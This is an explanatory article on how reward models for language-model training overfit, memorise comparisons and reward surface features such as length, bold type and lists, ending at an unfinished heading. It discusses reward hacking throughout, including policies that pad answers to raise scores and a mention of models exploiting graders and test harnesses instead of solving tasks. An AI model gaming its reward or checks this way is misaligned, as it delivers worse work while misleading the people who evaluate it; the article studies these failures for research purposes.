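# Overfitting, gaming and rater bias in reward models for language models

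## What is a reward model, and how is it used to train a language model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how much people would prefer that answer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots on requests where no program can check whether an answer is right, such as explaining a tax form or writing a poem. People first judge a sample of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

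Developers want a language model to give answers that serve people, but they train it on the reward model's score, which estimates what one group of people chose on one set of prompts. Researchers call this score the proxy reward. It stands in for a better measure, called the gold reward. The two can differ because the reward model fits chance patterns in its training data, because the language model learns to raise the score without giving better answers, or because the people who made the judgements had particular tastes and made mistakes.

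### The training pipeline

The standard method for training a language model with a reward model dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by a researcher who has trained many open models this way, traces the idea to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used people's choices between clips of play to train software agents on Atari games. InstructGPT applied a similar method to text.

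The process starts with supervised training. A raw language model only continues text, so it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of questions with good answers until it reliably replies to what a user asks. Recipes of that period used around 10,000 examples.

Developers next collect comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a rater chose. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs. Developers ask for choices because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either. The rating scales vary. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies the book, describes an eight-point scale for early versions of Anthropic's Claude that made raters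 prefer one answer, and a five-point scale that allowed ties on the public leaderboard Arena. Almost all developers then reduce the rating to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards how strongly the rater preferred the chosen answer.

In the third step, developers use these records to train a reward model. They usually add a small layer to the fine-tuned language model. This layer reads the model's internal state at the last token of the answer and outputs a single number. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. The single number has to combine everything that influenced the raters, which includes accuracy and tone but also length, formatting, the rater's culture and the layout of the rating screen.

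In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each answer as a whole, without human review, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

### From choices to scores

Raters supply choices, while the policy needs scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

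P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers score 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1.0, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3.0 gives 95%.

Training looks for the weights that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

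loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the rater chose the answer with score 2.0, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose the other one, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Each training step widens the gap in favour of the chosen answer. The size of the push equals the probability that the formula gave the rejected answer, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Comparisons that the model already gets right by a wide margin therefore contribute a small but nonzero amount.

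The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 101.0 give the same 73%. Since both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the fit. The comparisons therefore don't constrain the overall level of the scores for a prompt, and a 2.0 for an answer about printers and a 1.0 for an answer about billing do not show that the printer answer is better. The comparisons do constrain the gap between scores for the same prompt. Doubling both scores in the example would raise the prediction from 73% to 88%, so a gap of 1.0 fits best where raters split about 73 to 27.

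### Optimizing the policy without letting it drift

If the policy simply maximized the score, it would move towards whatever text the reward model happens to rate highest, including text unlike anything the raters saw. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters among the results of optimization gone wrong. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

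maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π writes to it, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of ln π(y | x) − ln π₀(y | x). It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and large when the policy often writes answers that π₀ would almost never write. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, as they are here.

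This objective has an exact solution:

best π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Under the optimal policy, the probability of each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels here too, so it doesn't matter that the comparisons leave the overall level of the scores undetermined. Developers cannot sum over all possible texts, so they approach the solution in small steps with algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO).

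The coefficient β sets how much a gain in score must be to offset a given distance from the starting model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely under the starting model, with scores of 2.0 and 1.0. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives the first answer 73% of the time, which matches the raters' predicted preference, and has moved 0.11 nats from the starting model. At β = 0.5 it gives that answer 88% of the time, and at β = 0.1 almost always. A low β can also make rare answers common. Suppose the starting model is a million times less likely to write some odd answer than an ordinary one. At β = 0.1, an advantage of 1.4 points in score is enough to make the two equally likely. If the reward model overrates the odd answer by that much, the penalty no longer keeps it rare.

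### Best-of-n and direct preference optimization

A reward model can also improve answers without changing the language model's weights. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n answers to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers often use this method as a baseline for reinforcement learning because it selects for high scores, and they can easily strengthen that selection by increasing n.

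Rejection sampling adds one step, which is to fine-tune the model on the selected answers. How those answers are selected matters, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. In a toy example in Lambert's book, there are four answers to each of five prompts. Keeping the best answer per prompt selects one for each, while keeping the five highest scores overall selects two for one prompt and none for another. The second rule relies on differences in scores across prompts, and the comparisons contain no information about those.

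Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, drops the separate reward model. Its derivation turns the exact solution above around, so that the score becomes a function of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · ln Z(x)

Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the Z(x) term, which is the same for both answers, disappears. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the comparisons and the two language models:

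loss = −ln σ(β · ln(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β · ln(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The policy now doubles as an implicit reward model: its score for an answer is β times the log of how much more likely the answer has become since training began. At β = 0.1, an implicit gap of 1.0 between two answers means that the odds between them have shifted by a factor of about 22,000. That sounds extreme, but the probability of a long answer is a product over hundreds of tokens, so small changes per token add up.

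DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, and many open models use it. Its plain form trains on a fixed set of answers, often from other models, and never scores new answers from the policy. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, training can lower the probability of both, as long as the rejected one falls further, and it is unclear which other answers become more likely. Lambert cites several comparisons in which reinforcement learning performed slightly better. DPO has no explicit reward model, but it still depends on raters' choices and can also optimize the policy too far.

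### Where developers still use learned rewards

Reward models are now used alongside programs that check answers automatically. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, for example by testing whether the final number matches or the software tests pass. A program gives the same verdict every time, uses almost no compute, and has fewer flaws for a policy to exploit than a learned approximation. The guide still sees a place for learned rewards in open-ended helpfulness, where there is mostly nothing a program can check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes the same division, with rule-based rewards dominant in mathematics and logic and RLHF used for open-ended prompts. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one,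 extend automatic scoring to some of those prompts.

Some training runs use both checkable answers and learned reward models. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, was trained for a long stage on problems with checkable answers, and its final stage combined such problems with general requests scored by preference reward models. It is hard to establish how much the leading closed models depend on learned rewards, because their developers do not publish full recipes.

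According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty once the reward came from a program, partly because that kind of reward is less prone to overoptimization. It can still be gamed, however. In *Lecture 9* of the course, Lambert also reports models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

### Three failures in one helpdesk

A company training a helpdesk assistant might hire raters, show them pairs of answers to customers' questions, and fit a reward model to their choices. If the reward model then gives extra points for length, this could have several causes, which call for different remedies.

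The reward model could be overfitting. Perhaps the company collected only a few hundred comparisons about printers, and in that batch the more accurate answer happened to be the longer one. The reward model learned to favor longer answers because of this coincidence. On new printer questions judged by the same raters, length doesn't predict which answer they prefer, so the model's accuracy drops. With more comparisons in the training data, the coincidence would disappear.

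The preference for longer answers could also come from rater bias. The raters don't have a broken printer to test the answers on, so they choose four paragraphs that look thorough over the two lines that fix the fault. A reward model that learns this preference predicts the raters' choices correctly but gives higher scores to answers that are less useful to customers. Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same raters would only strengthen this preference.

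Overoptimization can happen even with a large dataset and careful raters. Suppose the answers in the comparisons ran from 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones helped more because the short ones skipped steps. As the policy trains against a reward model fitted to these comparisons, its answers get longer, which helps customers at first. By the time the answers reach 2,000 words, with every step restated and followed by a warning, customers stop reading, but the score is still rising. Raising the score without improving what it is meant to measure is called gaming, or reward hacking. Overoptimization refers to the point where further training raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward.

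Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting by calling it a measurement problem rather than a generalization problem, because the policy does get better at the proxy but the proxy is the wrong target. But overoptimization can also involve a failure to generalize. The 2,000-word answer scores well partly because the reward model has extended a trend far beyond its data, to answers unlike those in the comparisons. Lambert also cites John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who divides the errors into approximation (the reward model cannot represent the preferences exactly), estimation (it overfits its training set) and optimization (the policy trains too hard against it). All three are measured against the raters' preferences, so they don't include bias in the preferences themselves.

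In a real system, these failures compound. For example, when raters slightly prefer longer answers, the reward model learns to score them slightly higher, and training the language model to maximize that score makes it consistently write longer answers.

The usual check on a reward model is to set some comparisons aside and count how often it gives the higher score to the answer that the rater chose. This catches overfitting but not rater bias, because it treats the raters' choices as correct. It also cannot rule out gaming, because the policy has not yet written the answers that will be scored wrongly. The helpdesk's reward model could rank every held-out pair as the raters did and still give its top score to the 2,000-word manual, since no pair contained one. Researchers at Anthropic used a stricter check in 2022. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half,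 and optimized a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, increases in that reward model's score stopped carrying over to the other's. Even this check would miss an error that both halves share, such as a preference for long answers throughout the rater pool.

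## How does a reward model overfit its comparison data?

Any large network can memorize random quirks in its training data if trained long enough. The Bradley-Terry loss gives reward models an additional weakness. When a pair of answers appears in the data only once, the loss keeps falling as the score gap in favor of the preferred answer grows, however large the gap already is.

### A loss with no lowest point

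Suppose a rater compares answers A and B only once and chooses A. The loss is −ln σ(d), where d is the score gap r(A) − r(B). It falls from 0.69 at equal scores to 0.05 at a gap of 3, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. Maximum likelihood picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, so here it pushes the gap to infinity, and statisticians say that the estimate diverges.

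One rater's choice is weak evidence for such a gap. If the true gap is 1, about 27 raters in 100 would choose B. If ten raters had judged the pair and nine had chosen A, the best-fitting gap would be ln 9, or about 2.2. But developers seldom pay ten people to judge the same two answers, so most pairs have only one rater's choice.

A soft label has the same effect as the nine-to-one split. Instead of treating A as the certain winner, the developer records a probability of 0.9 that A is better, and the loss becomes

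loss = −0.9 · ln σ(d) − 0.1 · ln(1 − σ(d))

The first term falls as d grows, and the second rises. The slope of the sum is σ(d) − 0.9, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.9, which again gives d = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If the gap exceeds 2.2, further training shrinks it, whereas with a hard label training keeps widening the gap however large it already is.

Training gives extra weight to comparisons that the reward model does not yet rank with confidence, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of models that answer in a single pass, calls "implicit hard-example mining". These include comparisons where the rater made a mistake or had unusual taste. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a model that confidently fits every choice also fits many that another rater would have reversed.

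A real reward model computes all scores from the same weights rather than setting each one independently, so the other comparisons limit the score gap for any single pair. They limit it less when the network can tell that pair apart from the rest, as a network with billions of weights often can. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives theoretical grounds for expecting such a model to approximate the true reward, but its analysis assumes a limit on the size of the network's weights, which ordinary training does not impose.

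The problem also occurs outside language models. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026), which ranks players from the results of their contests, attributes part of the plain Bradley-Terry formula's poor performance to severe overfitting when results are scarce. Its alternative method treats players as tied when their order is hard to determine. This method also overfits if it runs for too many updates, so the number of updates has to be chosen by cross-validation, which means repeatedly testing on data left out of the fit.

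Overfitting of this kind can raise the loss on new comparisons without changing the accuracy. Suppose a reward model ranks a new pair wrongly by a gap of 1, for a loss of 1.31, and further training makes every gap five times larger. The model still ranks every pair the same way, so its accuracy is unchanged, but the loss on this pair rises to 5.01. Multiplying all scores by five also has the same effect on the policy as dividing the KL coefficient β by five, so the policy moves much further even though the comparison data is the same.

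### The habit of training for one epoch

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes several attempts to have the reward model and the policy share one network. The policy trained on 2 million episodes and the reward model on at most 60,000 samples, so keeping the shared network good at both tasks would have taken many epochs (passes through the training data) on the reward data, and the reward model would have overfitted. The researchers went back to two networks.

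*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that a reward model overfit within a single epoch when its developers shuffled all the comparison pairs into one dataset. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so it could contribute to eight separate weight updates during one pass. The developers then put all the pairs from a prompt into a single update, which improved both accuracy and loss on the validation data. This also saved compute, because the network had to process each answer only once. The comparisons were the same in both cases, so the repeated updates on the same text had caused the overfitting.

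The team also stopped after one epoch because further epochs quickly overfitted, and many later developers copied this. Later reports disagree on how strict the rule needs to be. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) cites one epoch as standard practice, but its reward models were trained until accuracy on held-out comparisons stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. In a separate run of five epochs, that accuracy did not fall significantly. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), a third epoch brought no improvement over two when the researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When they trained all the weights, which they considered more prone to overfitting, they stopped after one epoch.

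*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, includes the broadest test of the habit of training for only one epoch. Its developers trained many reward models with different base models, data, learning rates and numbers of epochs. Eight of the 18 best had trained for two epochs, and several of those that later worked well for training a policy had also trained for more than one. But *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model for businesses, describes "catastrophic collapse in performance" when a reward model saw the same data a second time.

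These teams used different data and training settings, so a collapse in one team's training does not disprove the success another team reported. A single epoch is a cautious default. A developer who can set aside a validation set can use it to choose the number of epochs, as long as they track loss as well as accuracy.

### Iterative Data Smoothing

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how one comparison can ruin an otherwise good fit. Their example has three answers, each with a score that can be fitted freely. The true scores are 1 for A and 0 for B and C. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. The thousand comparisons bring the fitted gap between A and B close to its true value, but the single comparison drives the scores of A and C infinitely far apart. C wins that comparison with probability 0.27, and a policy that maximizes the score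 would then always give answer C.

Their theorem generalizes the example. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-answer problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted scores do arbitrarily worse than the true ones on new comparisons. The 0.09 comes from multiplying two probabilities: the rare pair appears exactly once with probability of about 0.37, and the worse answer then wins that comparison with probability 0.27. More data helps if each pair keeps its share of the dataset, since the estimates then converge to the true scores. But in the theorem, the rare pair becomes rarer as the dataset grows. Language data is closer to the theorem's case, because new prompts keep adding new pairs.

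The same simplified setting may explain why short training works. If all scores start equal, after one step of gradient descent each answer's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Answer A has about 730 wins and 270 losses against B, a difference of about 460. C's difference is at most 1, so A still scores highest even if C won their only comparison. But one step may leave the other scores far from their true values.

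Zhu and colleagues designed their algorithm to keep this caution about rare pairs while fitting the common ones properly. Each comparison starts with a hard label of 1 for the chosen answer. After every epoch, the algorithm moves the label towards the reward model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − m) · old label + m · predicted probability

The number m, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the labels move. Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a 60% chance of winning after one epoch. With m = 0.7, the paper's setting for its language models, the label falls from 1 to 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72. The best gap for this comparison falls from infinity to ln(0.72 / 0.28), or about 0.9.

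This treats common and rare pairs differently because of how fast their scores move relative to their labels. When a pair appears often, each epoch pushes its scores many times while its labels barely move, so the gap approaches the value that matches the raters' choices. When a pair appears once or twice, its label moves towards 0.5 before its scores have gone far, and the gap stays near zero. The learning rate and m must therefore be set so that scores move faster than labels for common pairs and slower for rare ones. Training must also stop in time, because in the paper's simplified analysis the algorithm gives every answer the same score if it runs to its end point. A variant that has the true scores as a possible end point performed worse in practice and also overfitted.

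The first experiment simulated 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 answers, using only one random seed. With ordinary training, the loss on the true distribution eventually rose. With the moving labels of Iterative Data Smoothing, it kept falling until it levelled off. For the second experiment, the researchers took pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and replaced the human choices with choices simulated from a reward model with 6 billion weights. They then trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights on these labels. The models with ordinary training began to overfit after one to two epochs, while the loss under Iterative Data Smoothing continued to fall.

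They then trained a small policy against each kind of reward model, using the 6-billion-weight model as the gold reward. The gold reward started to fall within a few thousand steps against the ordinary reward models, but kept rising against the smoothed ones. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the accuracy of the ordinary reward models hardly dropped, but the policies trained against them were still clearly worse. This fits the arithmetic above, in which accuracy does not measure inflated gaps.

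These experiments suit the method because the simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so their errors were random. Human raters also make errors that lean in the same direction, and averaging does not remove those. The paper acknowledges that bias may contribute to overfitting alongside the random variation it studies.

### What reward models memorize

Which human comparisons does a reward model memorize? Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this pair by pair. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, compares reward models that trained on a pair with reward models that did not:

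memorization = P(rater's choice | pair in the training data) − P(rater's choice | pair held out)

P is the probability that the reward model gives to the answer the rater chose, averaged over several training runs. If P is 0.95 with the pair in the training data and 0.90 without it, the model could predict the choice from other comparisons, and memorization, the difference between the two, is only 0.05. If P is 0.95 with the pair and 0.35 without it, memorization is 0.60, because the model gets the pair right only after training on it.

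The study used two datasets of people judging answers in their own conversations. PRISM supplied about 58,000 pairs, with answers from 21 language models and a score from 1 to 100 for each answer. The English part of Community Alignment supplied 137,000 pairs, with all answers written by one language model. For each dataset, the study trained 25 reward models on different subsets, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 models and held out from 5. Each user's comparisons stayed together, which kept a held-out user's preferences out of the training data.

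All the reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, and used LoRA to train about 2% as many weights as the full model has. The researchers trained them for three epochs, although stopping after one would have given better held-out accuracy. The extra two epochs lowered it from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The researchers accepted the lower accuracy because they wanted memorization to be visible. The training loss dropped sharply at the end of each epoch, which they take as a sign that the models had memorized the comparisons.

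To find out what the memorized pairs had in common, the study described each answer by 84 features, such as length, politeness and compliance with the request, and added the datasets' information about users and models. A small network then learned to predict memorization from the differences between the two answers in a pair. Its predictions accounted for 39% of the variation in memorization in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment. A method called SHAP calculated how much each feature contributed to each prediction.

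The reward models memorized most on easy pairs, where the raters' preference was strongest. In PRISM, a large difference between the user's two scores raised the model's confidence on pairs it had trained on, but had almost no effect on held-out pairs except at the extremes. The paper calls this a misallocation, since a good reward model would learn rules for the obvious cases and save memorization for the difficult ones. It attributes the problem to the shape of the loss. On an easy pair, the model can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the two responses' rewards, without risk of being wrong.

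Memorization here is measured as a difference in probability, so a pair that goes from 0.70 when held out to 0.98 in training counts as memorized even though the model ranks it correctly both times. Part of this result is therefore inflated confidence rather than changed rankings. The PRISM models were also trained with a loss term that depended on the strength of the user's preference, which may have affected how they fit pairs with strong preferences. Community Alignment has no such scores, and its models were trained without that term. Preference strength there was estimated from prompts that several users had answered, and it was again the best predictor of memorization, which makes the finding more credible.

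**Artifacts of the dataset.** In PRISM, the features recording which language model wrote each answer together contributed even more than the strength of preference. The reward models never saw the language models' names, so they must have picked up on writing style. They scored the language models in nearly the same order as the users did. When an answer from an unpopular language model won, the reward models predicted the choice poorly unless they had trained on that pair.

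A similar artifact appeared in Community Alignment, where reward models did much worse on held-out comparisons from users who had at most finished secondary school. These users' English and topics showed no difference from those of other users. They differed in that nearly all had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education.

The writing-style shortcut is hard to detect by testing on held-out PRISM comparisons, because it works on them too. If users like one of the 21 models best, recognizing its style helps predict those comparisons. The shortcut fails when the reward model scores answers from other sources, including the policy during training. Strictly speaking, this is not overfitting, and more comparisons of the same 21 models would not fix it. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or whole language models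 for testing.

Differences in length and complexity influenced the reward models more on held-out pairs than on training pairs. The models had learned a rule that longer answers win, and they memorized the exceptions. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs included very short winning answers, some only one word long. Similarly, the models readily predicted a win for an answer that did what the user asked, but had to memorize the cases where the user preferred a refusal. They have no memorized exceptions for new pairs, so they apply the simple rule even when it is wrong.

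These results come mainly from models with only 1 billion weights. A smaller version of the experiment on PRISM, using a model with 3 billion, found slightly more memorization and the same groups of features mattering most, but the paper draws no conclusions about models above 10 billion. Each held-out figure is noisy because it rests on five training runs. SHAP describes associations, so it cannot establish that a writing style caused a high score. LoRA probably leads to less memorization than training all the weights, while the two extra epochs probably led to more than is normal for a reward model. The amounts of memorization are therefore less informative than the patterns.

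### What changes to the fit can repair

Early stopping requires no extra training and limits the scores of rarely seen answers. But it ends training on all comparisons at once, whether or not the model has learned the common patterns. It also doesn't protect against shortcuts learned in the first epoch. A rule such as "longer answers win" is easy to learn and applies to many comparisons, so the model probably learns it early.

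Soft labels limit the gap between two responses' scores. For Command A, Cohere first trained the reward model for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, which several reward models had relabelled. It then trained on about 350,000 better ones, with labels based on the strength of the human preference or on several models' judgments. The most reliable comparisons were labelled 0.999, which corresponds to a gap of ln 999, or 6.9, and reliable ties were labelled 0.5, which corresponds to no gap. Labelling every comparison 0.9 would be cruder, since it would limit the gap between a correct answer and gibberish to 2.2.

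Labels that come from a model can reinforce that model's mistakes. Suppose a reward model has learned to favor length, and in one comparison a short, accurate answer won. If the model gives that answer only a 30% chance of winning, Iterative Data Smoothing with m = 0.7 lowers its label from 1 to 0.51, so a comparison that contradicted the preference for length now counts as a near tie. The method treats careless choices and informative exceptions alike, because both are rare and disagree with the model. Zhu and colleagues' experiments don't establish how much this matters, because they used the same large reward model to label the comparisons and evaluate the results.

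Margins use the strength of a preference differently. The developer replaces d in the loss with d − k, where k is larger for strong preferences, so the model has to separate those pairs further. The estimate is still not finite, because for a pair compared once, −ln σ(d − k) keeps falling however large d gets. Verhoeven and colleagues quote a finding by the developers of Meta's Llama 2 that a margin helped on clearly different answers but made the reward model worse on similar ones. Reward models most need help with similar answers. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) proposes margins that adjust during training, on the grounds that the plain loss is sensitive to noise and generalizes poorly.

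Regularization adds a penalty to the loss, and its effect depends on what the developer penalizes. For a pair compared once, a penalty of 0.01 · d² on the score gap d would lower the estimated gap from infinity to about 2.8. Other penalties act on the network itself. *Regularizing Hidden States* keeps training the model on text generation while it learns to score, so that its internal states stay useful beyond the comparisons. The paper reports better results on data unlike the training set. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds scores from non-negative factors, represents the uncertainty about each one, and also reports gains on unfamiliar data.

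*reWordBench* (2025) trains reward models with a penalty for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently. These models were also more robust to other kinds of rewriting that were not in their training, and using them to select responses or train a language model gave better answers. The penalty can make a reward model less dependent on exact wording or on one model's turns of phrase. It would do less to reduce a dependence on length, because a paraphrase of a long answer is usually also long.

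*When Distance Distracts* (2025) corrects a different feature of the loss. The last layer's update is the error 1 − σ(d) multiplied by the difference between the network's internal representations of the two answers. Two answers with similar representations therefore cause only a small update, even when the model ranks them wrongly. The paper normalizes the updates to reduce this effect, but states that this does not by itself solve problems of data quality or annotator bias.

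More data reduces the influence of each coincidence, though slowly. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), doubling the number of comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. If the first trend continued, a gain of 5 points from data alone would take more than 20 times as many comparisons. Using more varied data may be an easier way to improve a reward model. *RewardBench 2* combined two collections of comparisons and found that, for every base model it tried, the reward models did better on average than with either collection alone. One collection helped more with safety and the other with factual accuracy.

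The kind of variety matters because a reward model keeps using a shortcut as long as it predicts the winners in the data. Answers from more language models would make writing style a less reliable guide to the winner. Comparisons in which the shorter answer is better would weaken the rule about length, but only if raters choose that answer. Where they consistently prefer the longer one, a stronger penalty or stopping training earlier would only make the reward model predict their choices less accurately.

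## Which surface features does a reward model mistake for quality?

A reward model can score an answer higher because it is long, uses bullet points or agrees with the user. The answers that raters choose often have these surface features, but the features don't make an answer better. A comparison records which answer the rater chose but not why, so the model can learn to reward the wrong property.

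### Why comparisons leave the cause open

Suppose that in every comparison the helpdesk company collects, the better answer has one more correct step and is 50 words longer. Let a be the points the reward model gives for the extra step, and b the points it gives for the extra words. The score gap in every pair is a + b, and the loss depends only on that sum, so a reward model with a = 2 and b = 0 fits exactly as well as one with a = 0 and b = 2. If the policy then adds 50 words of filler, the first model gives nothing for them and the second gives 2 points. Comparisons between a short, complete answer and a padded one that lacks a step would distinguish the two models, but training on them corrects the second only if the raters choose the complete answer.

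A reward model can have large effects even when it copies a weak preference accurately. Suppose raters see pairs that differ only in formatting and choose the bulleted version 55% of the time. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.2, and a reward model that learns it exactly scores the bulleted version higher in every such pair. At β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the odds of a bulleted answer by e², or 7.4, so a policy that used bullets half the time would use them 88% of the time. Because even an accurate reward model favors bullets in every pair, a count of which version scores higher is weak evidence of exaggeration unless people have judged the same pairs.

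### Length

Several early teams noticed that answers grew longer when they trained a policy against a reward model, but they mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In 2023, *A Long Way to Go* measured how much of the gain in score came from length. It used 19,600 human comparisons of answers to general questions (WebGPT), 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies that a language model wrote when told to be more or less helpful (RLCD).

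The researchers trained a policy with 7 billion weights on each of three datasets. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. They sorted the answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each group. If the policy had learned to write better answers of the same length, scores would have risen within the groups. Rises within groups made up only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from the shift to longer answers. The 2% is uncertain because the lengths before and after training barely overlapped on WebGPT, but in a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, rises within groups still made up only 15% of the gain.

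The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may favor longer answers. Such a preference can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model on WebGPT produced longer texts than the length formula did but won only 48% of the time. The paper suggests that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers.

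The training comparisons favored longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 56% of the choices on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. On most training pairs, the reward models kept giving both answers nearly the same score. Where a large gap developed, the longer answer usually scored higher, including on pairs where the shorter answer had been preferred.

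To test whether the imbalance caused this, the researchers removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the reward model had learned little besides length. On Stack, the correlation also disappeared, but accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, still well above chance, so that reward model could learn from other features. On RLCD, the correlation fell only to 0.62, so the imbalance can't have been its only source.

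### Lists, bold type and emoji

Formatting is also easy for a policy to change. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted formats in the answers behind about 50,000 votes from the public leaderboard Arena. Lists appeared in 39% of the winning answers and 32% of the losing ones, and bold type in 7.6% and 4.5%. Emoji were rare in both groups. The difference for bold type was much larger in comparisons judged by GPT-4, an OpenAI model that researchers often use as an automatic rater, where it appeared in 43% of winning answers and 17% of losing ones. These counts can't establish that formatting decided the votes, since better language models may also use more of it.

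The researchers took 200 answers with bold type, 200 with lists and 200 with emoji, and compared each with a copy that had only that format removed. GPT-4 chose the version with bold type in 90% of pairs, the one with a list in 76% and the one with emoji in 87%. An open reward model called FsfairX scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of pairs and the list version in 68.5%, but the emoji version in only 15%. Its preferences on bold type and emoji matched its training data, where bold type was slightly more common in winning answers than in losing ones (2.4% against 1.7%) and emoji slightly less common (0.5% against 0.6%). ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several aspects of content separately, was neutral about lists, at 50.5%, but scored the bold version higher in 98% of pairs.

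A second experiment showed that very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 comparisons and deleted every one that contained the format being tested. A reward model trained on the remainder scored the version with a list higher in 51% of test pairs. They then added comparisons in which the winner had a list and the loser was the same answer without it. When these made up 0.14% of the data, the share rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7%, or roughly 500 comparisons, it reached 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% of such comparisons raised the share from 57.5% to 88%.

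A few hundred pairs can teach a reward model to favor a format when the two answers in each pair have the same content, because the model can then lower its loss on these pairs only by rewarding the format. The base data also contained no pairs in which a list lost. Such pairs would have counteracted the bias, and ordinary data does contain them. The experiment therefore shows how sensitive a reward model can be under favorable conditions, and 500 biased pairs may not have the same effect in every dataset.

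Policies trained against the biased reward models used more bold type and more lists. The increase was larger with PPO and with a version of DPO that keeps scoring new answers than with DPO on a fixed set. Deleting formatted comparisons didn't prevent the increase, since a policy trained on the rankings of the reward model without any added pairs also used more of both formats.

### *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

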